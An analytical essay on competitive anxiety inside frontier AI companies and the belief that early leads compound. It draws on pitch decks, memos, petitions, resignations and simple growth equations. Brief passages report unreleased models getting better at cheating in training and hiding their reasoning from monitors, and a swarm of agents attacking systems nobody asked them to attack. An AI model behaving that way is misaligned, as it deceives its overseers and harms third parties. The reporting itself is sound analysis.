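# Competitive anxiety inside frontier AI companies and the belief that early leads compound

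## The frontier companies and the idea that an early lead will grow

A frontier company trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. Very few companies work at this level. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the industry, covers five of them in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI grew out of Elon Musk's company xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

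Which companies count as frontier companies is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI has no formal criteria for including a firm in *AI companies*, its database of revenue, staff and funding. According to the database's notes, it goes by how close a firm's models are to the frontier or how much business the firm does. Commentators often count fewer companies, and they disagree about which ones. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, writes that there were three dominant companies until recently but now sees only Anthropic and Google, because he thinks OpenAI will run short of capital. A week earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had also described a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI.

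According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Several of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### What the companies compete for

Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the companies dislike the word "race" in public but are racing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), AI that improves itself, talent, and the best models, or at least the best test scores. They also compete for customers, who bring in the money, and for chips, on which they spend most of it.

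Capability is the hardest of these to compare, because any single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) covers a narrow range and soon becomes too easy. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Parekh reported that in late November 2026 the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored about 174. These scores cover only released models. OpenAI had just published figures for an unreleased model that predicts text better than any model it sells, so outsiders cannot tell from the index which company's internal models are ahead.

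A lead can be measured as a lag or as a capability gap, and one can change while the other stays the same. The lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, usually given in months. The capability gap is the difference in ability between them at one moment. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills, based on when the best closed models had reached the top open-weight model's score. The gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the pace of progress. If a follower stays six months behind while the leader's yearly gain rises from 10 points to 20, the gap grows from about 5 points to about 10. Someone who watches only the gap will think the follower is falling further behind, even though the lag hasn't changed.

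OpenAI had the early lead with the public after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but by May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer described it as playing catch-up to Anthropic. Pejic put third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. ChatGPT still leads among consumers, while Anthropic sells more to businesses.

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run models, and it requires chips, data centres and electricity. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Its estimates for the end of 2025 have wide ranges, and those for the top companies overlap.

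| Company | Known for | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Claude | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Llama | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These amounts have since grown a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud providers, while the Google and Meta laboratories use their parent companies' own compute. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

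Staff, including senior staff, often move between the companies. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese-language report, described several moves that summer. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AI work on proteins, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng resigned from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, citing exhaustion, and two days later she was reported to be joining OpenAI to lead its research on self-improving AI. Each such move strengthens one company and carries knowledge out of another. Spillover means any route by which one company's advances reach its rivals, such as departing staff, published research or imitation of a model's outputs.

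### The argument in three steps

Many people in the AI industry believe that a small lead will grow until it decides who wins. Their argument has three steps.

The first is that better AI helps a company get more of what it needs to build AI. A better model earns more revenue, which attracts investment, and both pay for compute. It may also draw researchers who want to work with the best systems. The model can also do some of the research itself. Much of this work now goes through coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human input. In the strong form of this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that progress had become drastically faster since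 about the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors.

The second step is that these resources go mostly to whoever is ahead. This does not follow from the first step, because if investors and customers rewarded every frontier company in proportion to its size, the companies would all speed up together and stay in the same order. Anyone who believes that an early lead will grow must therefore explain why the leader gets more than its share. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) gave one reason when Anthropic filed to go public: the first company to list would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. Pejic similarly wrote after the sale that in frontier AI "cash often translates linearly to model quality".

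The believer's third step is to conclude from the first two that a small early lead becomes permanent. Such a lead is a compounding advantage, meaning that it gives the leader the means to extend it and pull away. Amodei applied the idea to countries in a January 2025 essay. In the passage that 404 Media quoted, he argued that if China could not get enough chips, the United States and its allies might turn "a temporary lead" into "a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones. He called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether such a situation would last.

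A little arithmetic shows what the third step takes for granted. Let *g* be the capability gap. Suppose the lead feeds on itself at a yearly rate *r*, while spillover and the follower's own efforts wear it down at a rate *s*. Then

*dg/dt* = (*r* − *s*)·*g*, so that *g*(*t*) = *g*₀·e^((*r* − *s*)*t*),

where *g*₀ is the gap at the start. With *r* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.3, the gap doubles about every three and a half years. Swap the two numbers and it halves in the same time. The size of the early lead does not affect the direction at all. Real rates would shift from year to year, and a new training method could wipe out a lead overnight, so the formula is no forecast. But steps one and two concern only *r*. Someone can accept both and still reject the conclusion, on the ground that advances leak to rivals faster than the lead renews itself.

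### Two documents from the spring of 2023

Both sides of this disagreement were on paper within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

Anthropic was then two years old and had released its first Claude chatbot in March. TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck the company had prepared for investors, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* summarised the plan. Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times as powerful as the AI of the day. Training would take about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic told investors that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone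 to catch up in subsequent cycles".

That is nearly the pure form of the belief, with a date attached, but it comes from a sales document. A company that trails the market leader and needs billions has good reason to tell investors that the opportunity will soon be gone. The deck is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff privately expected, and better evidence that the founders thought investors would find the idea plausible. Some outsiders took the prospect seriously and disliked it. VentureBeat connected the plan with warnings of "industrial capture", in which a handful of firms and individuals control much of what AI development needs.

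Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, argued the opposite in a memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", which he posted on an internal system in early April 2023. Fortune (2023) explained that "moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for whatever protects a business from competitors. Colleagues shared the memo thousands of times, according to an unnamed person cited in *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023). A consulting firm published the full text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023).

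Sernau wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI was positioned to win "this arms race". He argued that while the two companies watched each other, the loose community of people who build on freely available models had overtaken both. His main example was LLaMA, a Meta model whose parameters leaked in early March. Within weeks, outsiders had adapted it to run on a laptop and taught it to follow instructions. They used low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small add-on and leaves most of the model unchanged, so that an improvement costs about $100 and takes less than a day. Vicuna, one of the resulting models, cost $300 to train. Its makers used conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. This was an early case of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy part of its ability cheaply.

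Sernau also doubted that secrecy could help. Google's researchers were regularly leaving for other companies, he wrote, "so we can assume they know everything we know". In the formula's terms, he thought *s* was very large.

His evidence was weaker than his tone suggested. Much of it came from people comparing chatbot answers, and a small model can do well in such comparisons without being able to do difficult work. He himself called Vicuna's evaluation method suspect. Patel and Ahmad published the memo with a note saying that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Love and colleagues noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had recently told investors that a decade of investment had positioned the company well.

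The two documents conflict less than they first appear to, because Anthropic's prediction was about who could train the best models, while Sernau was mostly asking who would pay for them once free ones were nearly as good. A company could keep its technical lead and still earn little from it if most customers are content with last year's capabilities at a tenth of the price. A company with loyal customers may also keep them after a rival's model has passed its own.

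### Three worries that reports run together

When people who work on AI say they are afraid, they may mean quite different things.

One fear among people at frontier AI companies is that their company will fall behind. Sernau described this as "looking over our shoulders at OpenAI". According to Pejic, one bad market could have made either Anthropic or OpenAI lose its place before the share sale.

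Another is personal. An engineer may expect the models to take over the skills that now command a high salary, or may think that the time for getting rich is nearly over. "This is the last chance to build generational wealth," Sheridan Clayborne told a San Francisco news site, as quoted in a column carried by To Vima. He feared that a "permanent underclass" would follow. Clayborne works among AI start-ups, not at a frontier company, so his remark is better evidence of the mood in the city than of the mood inside the laboratories. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, reports that the average stake among Anthropic's 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million at the shares' opening price in November 2026. Amodei has worried that people join for the wrong reasons, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in August. But someone can want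 the money without fearing that the chance to earn it will pass, so a recruit drawn by the pay may not be anxious at all.

The third fear is about what the technology may do. Amodei lists loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. He was alarmed partly by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. This third fear also includes worry about other people's livelihoods. Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, wrote that most people she knows in the industry "think the median person is screwed" and have no idea what to do about it.

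Competitive anxiety here means fear of losing ground to rivals, either for one's company or for one's own career. A rough test is to imagine that the speaker's company is safely ahead and the speaker's own future is secure. Competitive anxiety should then fade, while fear of a dangerous technology would remain and might get worse. The test is useful for any statement by staff, including the petition that some of them signed in 2026, because the same person can hold all three fears and express them together.

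Commercial competition and fear of harm also reinforce each other. Amodei holds that commercial racing makes the dangers more acute, and he proposes pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI to give safety work time. But fear of harm can also be a reason to stay ahead. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Sun, described researchers who expect mass job losses, some of whom see a chance that AI will kill everyone, and who build it anyway. If leads compound, a cautious company that steps back may give a careless one a permanent advantage, so its staff can regard speed as a safety measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that a leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

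## What workers inside the companies report

### Fear for the company

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 with strong benchmark results, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to a report by the news site The Information, quoted in Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). He postponed work on advertising and other projects so that more people could improve the chatbot. In a memo the week before, he had told staff to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds" because of Google's recovery. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the order through its own unnamed sources, one of whom said Altman had called for a "surge".

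The memo is much better evidence of what worried Altman than of what worried the people who received it. For *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) spoke to two people who took it quite differently. A former OpenAI researcher thought the threat was serious and said that if Google's models became better outright, "it's basically going to kill OpenAI's API business", which sells software developers access to its models. The researcher thought Google might also destroy the market for ChatGPT subscriptions by giving Gemini away. But an employee who works on ChatGPT and its coding products described the company as focused rather than panicked. This employee welcomed the order because OpenAI had been getting distracted, and did not expect large numbers of developers to leave for Google.

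Two people are too few to establish what the mood was, and a current employee has some reason to sound calm to a reporter. The former researcher's fear is also fairly ordinary, since a rival with a better product and far more cash can ruin a business whether or not leads in AI compound. Altman's own view seems closer to the compounding belief. Someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking told Kahn and colleagues that Altman regards a new competitive threat as a kind of pandemic, which a company must fight before the rival gets much traction. That comparison makes sense only if a rival's small gains tend to grow.

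A code red is also a management tool. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, described the company's 2025 alert, which was due to last eight weeks, as a way to set priorities. OpenAI had called earlier ones over the Chinese company DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude, and Google called its own after ChatGPT appeared. Employees who have been through several may see a new one as a change of schedule rather than the sign of alarm that outsiders take it to be.

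At Google DeepMind, the trouble looked more like discouragement. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) cites half a dozen current and former employees who said poor morale was contributing to late model releases. The company's most powerful new model was months behind schedule at the time. The delays could easily have hurt morale too, since people tend to lose heart when they watch their company slip. Six people are a very small part of a laboratory that employs thousands, but if they are right, fear of falling behind doesn't always make a company faster.

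### Long hours and a closing window

Workers at several companies describe extreme hours but disagree about the reasons. An October 2025 Wall Street Journal story found top researchers and executives regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. Several researchers compared their situation to war. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said they were trying "to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". He also called the work "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now", which suggests curiosity more than fear.

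Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the same newspaper that "it's a competition against time". Her meaning is less clear in the longer quotation in PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, where she goes on to say that she did not want good ideas to go unexplored. Many of the workers in the story said that the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, but they also said repeatedly that they worked these hours by choice. Curiosity and ambition can also lead people to work 90-hour weeks, so such hours alone are not a measure of competitive anxiety.

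TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) summarised BBC interviews from the summer of 2026, in which people sounded much less willing. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said major pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, and recalled regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs. This person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, except before a release.

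At Meta, workers said that managers "drafted" people onto AI teams with little warning. "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit," a former employee said. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, said that the company had moved processors and memory to AI projects, that other teams' systems then failed more often, and that engineers worked through the night to repair them. These accounts describe insecurity and overwork, and they come mostly from people who have left. TechSpot ties the workload to the AI race, but the workers it quotes talk about managers, reviews and broken systems, and none of them mentions a rival laboratory.

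Researchers with the rarest skills are in a much stronger position, because the companies compete to hire them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Noam Shazeer, a prominent Google researcher, left for OpenAI, and that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left. Yet some of these researchers reportedly worry that they have less and less time to earn a premium for their expertise, because AI will take over more of the work of building AI and weaken their bargaining power. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said that clients with large shareholdings often ask her what happens if their luck changes.

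This is a fear for one's own career, and the company's success could make it worse. If Anthropic pulled far ahead of OpenAI, its engineers' shares would rise in value, but their skills might become obsolete sooner. Even Amodei, who is wealthy enough not to worry about money, has described something similar. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that being good at writing code was "like a part of my identity" and that it had shaken him to realise that AI systems would do it far better.

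Jasmine Sun, whose reporting on the "permanent underclass" came up earlier, thinks such fears help explain why so much talent flows to a few companies. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people in AI spread the belief that anyone without "literal equity in frontier AI" will have no economic leverage. To those who believe this, a job at OpenAI or Anthropic looks like a way to safety. But Sun has no count of how many people at the companies hold the belief. Her essay draws on 50 or more interviews with economists and policy experts as well as technical researchers, as she explains in *notes on AI, labor, and China*. Her summary of the mood is also largely about other people's prospects, not the speakers' own.

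In Axios's account of the hiring contest, researchers also said they cared about access to compute, influence over what a company builds, and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A recruiter mentioned "some ego about changing the world". Any of these motives can lead someone to write a resignation letter and then take a job at a rival.

### The petition of July 2026

More insiders have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement published in July, than any other statement. One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta on 29 July, and the number had passed 1,300 by September. The signatories believe that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support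 an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

The signatories address competition directly in one sentence, writing that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". This describes the companies' position, and a person can agree with it without personally fearing a loss. The signatories also don't explain where the pressure comes from. A company might refuse to slow down because it thinks it could never regain a lost lead, or because its customers would go elsewhere next quarter.

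Seventy-six signatories added personal comments, and several described competitive pressure. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" towards the point at which AI can improve itself explosively, and said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that margins for error would shrink "under international competitive pressures". Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, objected to a "mindless race". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Alex Zhao, another OpenAI researcher, compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks.

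All four fear the race, but none expresses a fear that their own employer will lose it. Gao would still worry if OpenAI were safely in front, because he is afraid of what happens when anyone reaches the finish. By the test in the previous section, this is fear of the technology, and competition is the reason nobody can act on that fear. Other comments hardly mention rivals. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years testing AI capabilities, wrote that the recent pace had been "a shock".

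Company leaders also signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic employees therefore took little risk by signing, and some may have signed partly because their superiors had. Employees could also sign and still want their company to win, since no company would lose its place in a slowdown that bound them all.

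Most staff did not sign. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in November 2026, and Kahn and colleagues put OpenAI's staff at 3,200 a year earlier. Even if all 1,171 signatories had worked for one of those two companies, they would have made up only about a seventh of the combined workforce, and many worked at Google, Meta or smaller firms. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been cautious, or not got round to signing.

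### Why some people left

Jacob Coxon gave the most direct description of competitive fear inside a frontier company. He worked on making models more capable, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026 until he resigned that September. In the post announcing his resignation, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would behave as responsibly as they would.

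Coxon was more careful in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said it sometimes felt as though there was "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that this could help justify pushing ahead. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was concerned about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

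Coxon hedges twice in describing his colleagues' attitude, and he reports no case in which it had yet led to worse conduct at Anthropic. His own fear was of the models. He told New York Magazine that the work had at first felt much like other mathematical research, until he considered what the next models could probably do and realised that they might frighten him. Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), a Chinese account of the magazine's article, retells the exchange. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that he said on BBC television that staff who remained were frightened too, and that without a slowdown soon there was "a strong chance" that AI would end humanity.

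Axios' *The AI twilight zone* called Coxon a low-level employee, and four months is a short time to judge a company of thousands. But two senior colleagues who still worked there backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That supports Coxon's description of the motive, though neither man was quoted as saying anything about paranoia.

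Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 expressed worry about the state of the world and some disappointment with how people act on their values. Readers have often taken it as a protest against the race, but the quoted passages do not support that reading and are not evidence of fear of rivals. "The world is in peril," he wrote, and not only from AI or bioweapons but from "a whole series of interconnected crises" (quoted in Hot Air, 2026). He had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) grouped his letter with warnings about companies that move too fast, and introduced him as the head of the Safeguards Research team. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

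The departures that week had little in common beyond their timing. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising, which Altman had put off during the code red, and over ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Two co-founders of xAI resigned within 24 hours of each other, and CNN could not establish why. Eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind later gave New York Magazine similarly varied reasons for leaving. Some feared loss of control, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. The writer on Huxiu argues that these people had all lost trust in their leaders, since most had known about the dangers when they joined. Some said that managers had listened earnestly, promised change and then done nothing.

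### Fear of the models themselves

By November 2026, employees' fear of harm centered on particular systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources said these models were getting better at cheating in training and at hiding their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

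The employees' fears were mostly about harm. Their concerns about competition centered on executives, who they feared would choose profits over safety. Several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed for security reasons.

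The Financial Times reported in September on stress and burnout among people who work on AI risk. ETNews's *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”* ("Are we making a monster?", 2026), a Korean summary of that story, mentions developers who had taken sick leave or resigned. But its leading example is the UK AI Security Institute, where several employees took leave because of psychological difficulties. The institute is a government body that tests frontier models from outside and does not compete in the market, so competitive anxiety about an employer cannot explain the strain there. The story is good evidence that studying dangerous systems is hard on people, but it provides little evidence about the effects of rivalry.

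Some statements combine several worries. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which Hieu Pham of OpenAI wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". In the rest of the post, he asked what would be left for humans to do, which sounds as much like a worry about work and purpose as about survival.

Others were less certain or less alarmed. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote in September that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) covered his post alongside Coxon's resignation, although Clark was much less certain than Coxon. Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes in how much is at stake, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow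 the AI race* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless kept training more powerful models, so we can infer little about the company's speed from a senior scientist's dislike of racing.

### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain

Very few of these people say that they themselves are afraid of losing. Coxon attributes that fear to his colleagues, Marks attributes it to the companies, and Mills's sources attribute it to their executives. Altman's memo comes closest to a first-hand statement. The simplest explanation is that competitive anxiety is less common among staff than outsiders suppose, and that staff are troubled by fear of the technology instead. Another possible explanation is that they conceal their competitive anxiety.

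Employees have good reasons to conceal fear that their company is falling behind. Many hold shares, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Admitting that a rival is pulling ahead suggests that those shares are worth less, whereas warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to end humanity also implies that the company has built something remarkable. Axios noted that critics hear such warnings as hypocrisy or as "fear-based marketing". Owning shares should therefore make it somewhat easier for employees to voice fear of harm in public than fear for the company. It can't account for all of the warnings, since calls for regulation and for a halt to training could also hurt a company's value.

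Coxon is a useful but imperfect exception. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain by talking up the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised in the same post.

Accounts from people who leave are biased too, because those who resign in protest are almost by definition the most unhappy, and those who stay contentedly rarely write about it. Silence is also hard to interpret. According to Huxiu, companies may make departing staff agree not to criticise them or lose shares that have already vested. Such an agreement would suppress complaints of every kind.

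The anonymous sources in different reports cannot be added together, because some of them may be the same people. In September Axios's reporters had been talking for months with "dozens of people" inside the companies, and in November Mills had more than two dozen sources, not all of whom worked at the companies. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) conceded that the insiders' vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". Its reporters still thought it reckless to ignore them, because staff see models that the public has not. That argument is fair when applied to the dangers of the technology, which insiders do have better information about. It carries less weight for the belief that leads compound, because employees know their own company's unreleased models but mostly have to guess at their rivals'.

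A survey of whether frontier-company staff fear falling behind could settle much of this, but none with a representative sample appears to have been published. The closest surveys cover other topics. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers in general, and the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, asked respondents how much AI increased the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Even an anonymous survey of fear at the frontier companies would need separate questions about the company, the respondent's career and the technology. Otherwise it would mix up these three worries, as the interviews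 do.

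## When AI that does AI research would widen a lead

People who believe that early leads compound most often point to AI that does AI research. A model writes the code for an experiment, runs it and analyses the results. Researchers use what they learn to train a better model and give that model a larger part in the next round. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. If this trend went far enough, it would lead to a system that could design and build its own successor without human help. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, adding that this outcome is not inevitable.

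Every step of the loop can lose some of the gain. An idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. People still have to check the results, and a new model helps nobody until its training is finished. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a miniature version of the loop. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked a leading AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so from a single prompt. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried many changes, some of which apparently worked. The new model was still far weaker than the one that built it, mainly because an ordinary user gets so little compute.

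People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback loops of very different strength. The economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write in a METR research note that some authors apply it to any help that models give in building models, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research that needs no humans. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces this family of terms to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion". By the loosest definition, the loop is already running at every frontier company. Whether it widens a lead depends on how strong it is and on whether it is stronger at one company than at its rivals.

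### Two companies and one equation

The simplest model of the loop is

*dA/dt* = *k*·*A*^φ,

where *A* is a company's capability, *k* is its research input, such as staff and compute, and φ (phi) is how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If φ is 0, better models do nothing to speed up research. If φ is 1, a model that is 10 percent better makes progress 10 percent faster, and capability grows exponentially. Below 1, percentage growth slows down over time, and above 1 it keeps speeding up. The value of φ is a net figure, because discoveries also tend to get harder as a field advances, which pulls it down.

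Suppose that the leader starts at 1.2 and the follower at 1.0. Both have *k* = 1, time is in years, and no advances leak from one company to the other. If *A*₀ is a company's starting capability, the equation has these solutions:

- for φ = 0.5, *A*(*t*) = (√*A*₀ + *t*/2)²
- for φ = 1, *A*(*t*) = *A*₀·e^*t*
- for φ = 1.5, *A*(*t*) = 1/(1/√*A*₀ − *t*/2)²

After 18 months the two companies stand as follows.

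| φ | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.11 | 0.34 | 2.3 months |
| 1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 2.2 months |
| 1.5 | 37.7 | 16.0 | 2.36 | 21.7 | 2.1 months |

The ratio starts at 1.2 in every case. With weak feedback (φ = 0.5), it falls towards 1, although the absolute gap keeps growing slowly. With φ = 1, it stays at 1.2. With φ = 1.5, the ratio rises, and the leader's capability in the equation becomes infinite after about 22 months.

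But the lag never changes. In all three cases the follower is about two months behind at the start, and it is exactly as far behind after 18 months. The reason is that a company's speed in this model depends only on its own capability and its own inputs, and not on the date. When the follower reaches 1.2, it is where the leader was at the start, with the same inputs, so from then on it follows the same path about two months later. In symbols, the lag is

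(1/*k*) ∫ *A*^(−φ) *dA*, taken from 1.0 to 1.2,

and the current time *t* does not appear in it. The result also doesn't depend on how anyone measures capability. If someone used the square of *A* instead, the ratios and gaps would be different, but the follower would match each of the leader's models on the same day as before.

Feedback therefore changes how much of a capability advantage a two-month lead gives. The leader has 11 percent more capability than its rival in the first row of the table and 136 percent more in the last. That difference could matter a great deal to customers, or to a government worried about cyberattacks. But if a decisive ability appears at a certain level of *A*, the leader is alone in having it for about two months in every row. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those two months to change the rival's situation, for example by buying up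 chips the rival needs.

The infinite value at φ = 1.5 is a sign that the equation no longer describes anything real. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. Each trip around the loop takes time, and capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per trip quickly shrinks towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

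### How the lag itself could grow

The lag grows if the leader has more to put into research. Give the leader 25 percent more input, so that its *k* is 1.25, and the follower falls behind by a further three months every year. This is true for all three values of φ, because the lag grows at a yearly rate of

*k*(leader)/*k*(follower) − 1.

Taking away a fifth of the follower's inputs has the same effect. If the follower lost nearly all of its compute, the lag could grow to many years.

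By the same calculation, a company with a better model can lose its lead to a rival with more chips or people, even when feedback is strong. If the company that starts at 1.0 instead has 25 percent more input than its rival, it catches up in about nine months and then moves ahead, again for all three values of φ.

Spillover shortens the lag, and it can do so even while the capability gap is widening. If φ = 1 and leaks from the leader close the gap at a rate of 30 percent a year, the gap follows the formula for *dg/dt* given earlier, with *r* = 1 and *s* = 0.3. After three years the gap is eight times as large, but the lag has fallen from about two months to less than one. An analyst could therefore truthfully report that the follower is further behind than ever, based on the capability gap, or that it has almost caught up, based on the lag.

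In the equation, a company can't lengthen its lead just by keeping its best model for its own researchers. Each company's research already depends only on its own model, so perfect secrecy keeps the lag constant. A leader that sells its best coding agent would lose some of its lead, because rivals can use the agent to build their own models. To lengthen the lag, the leader would need another advantage, such as more compute to run its AI researchers or a shorter wait between models.

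### How fast the models are improving

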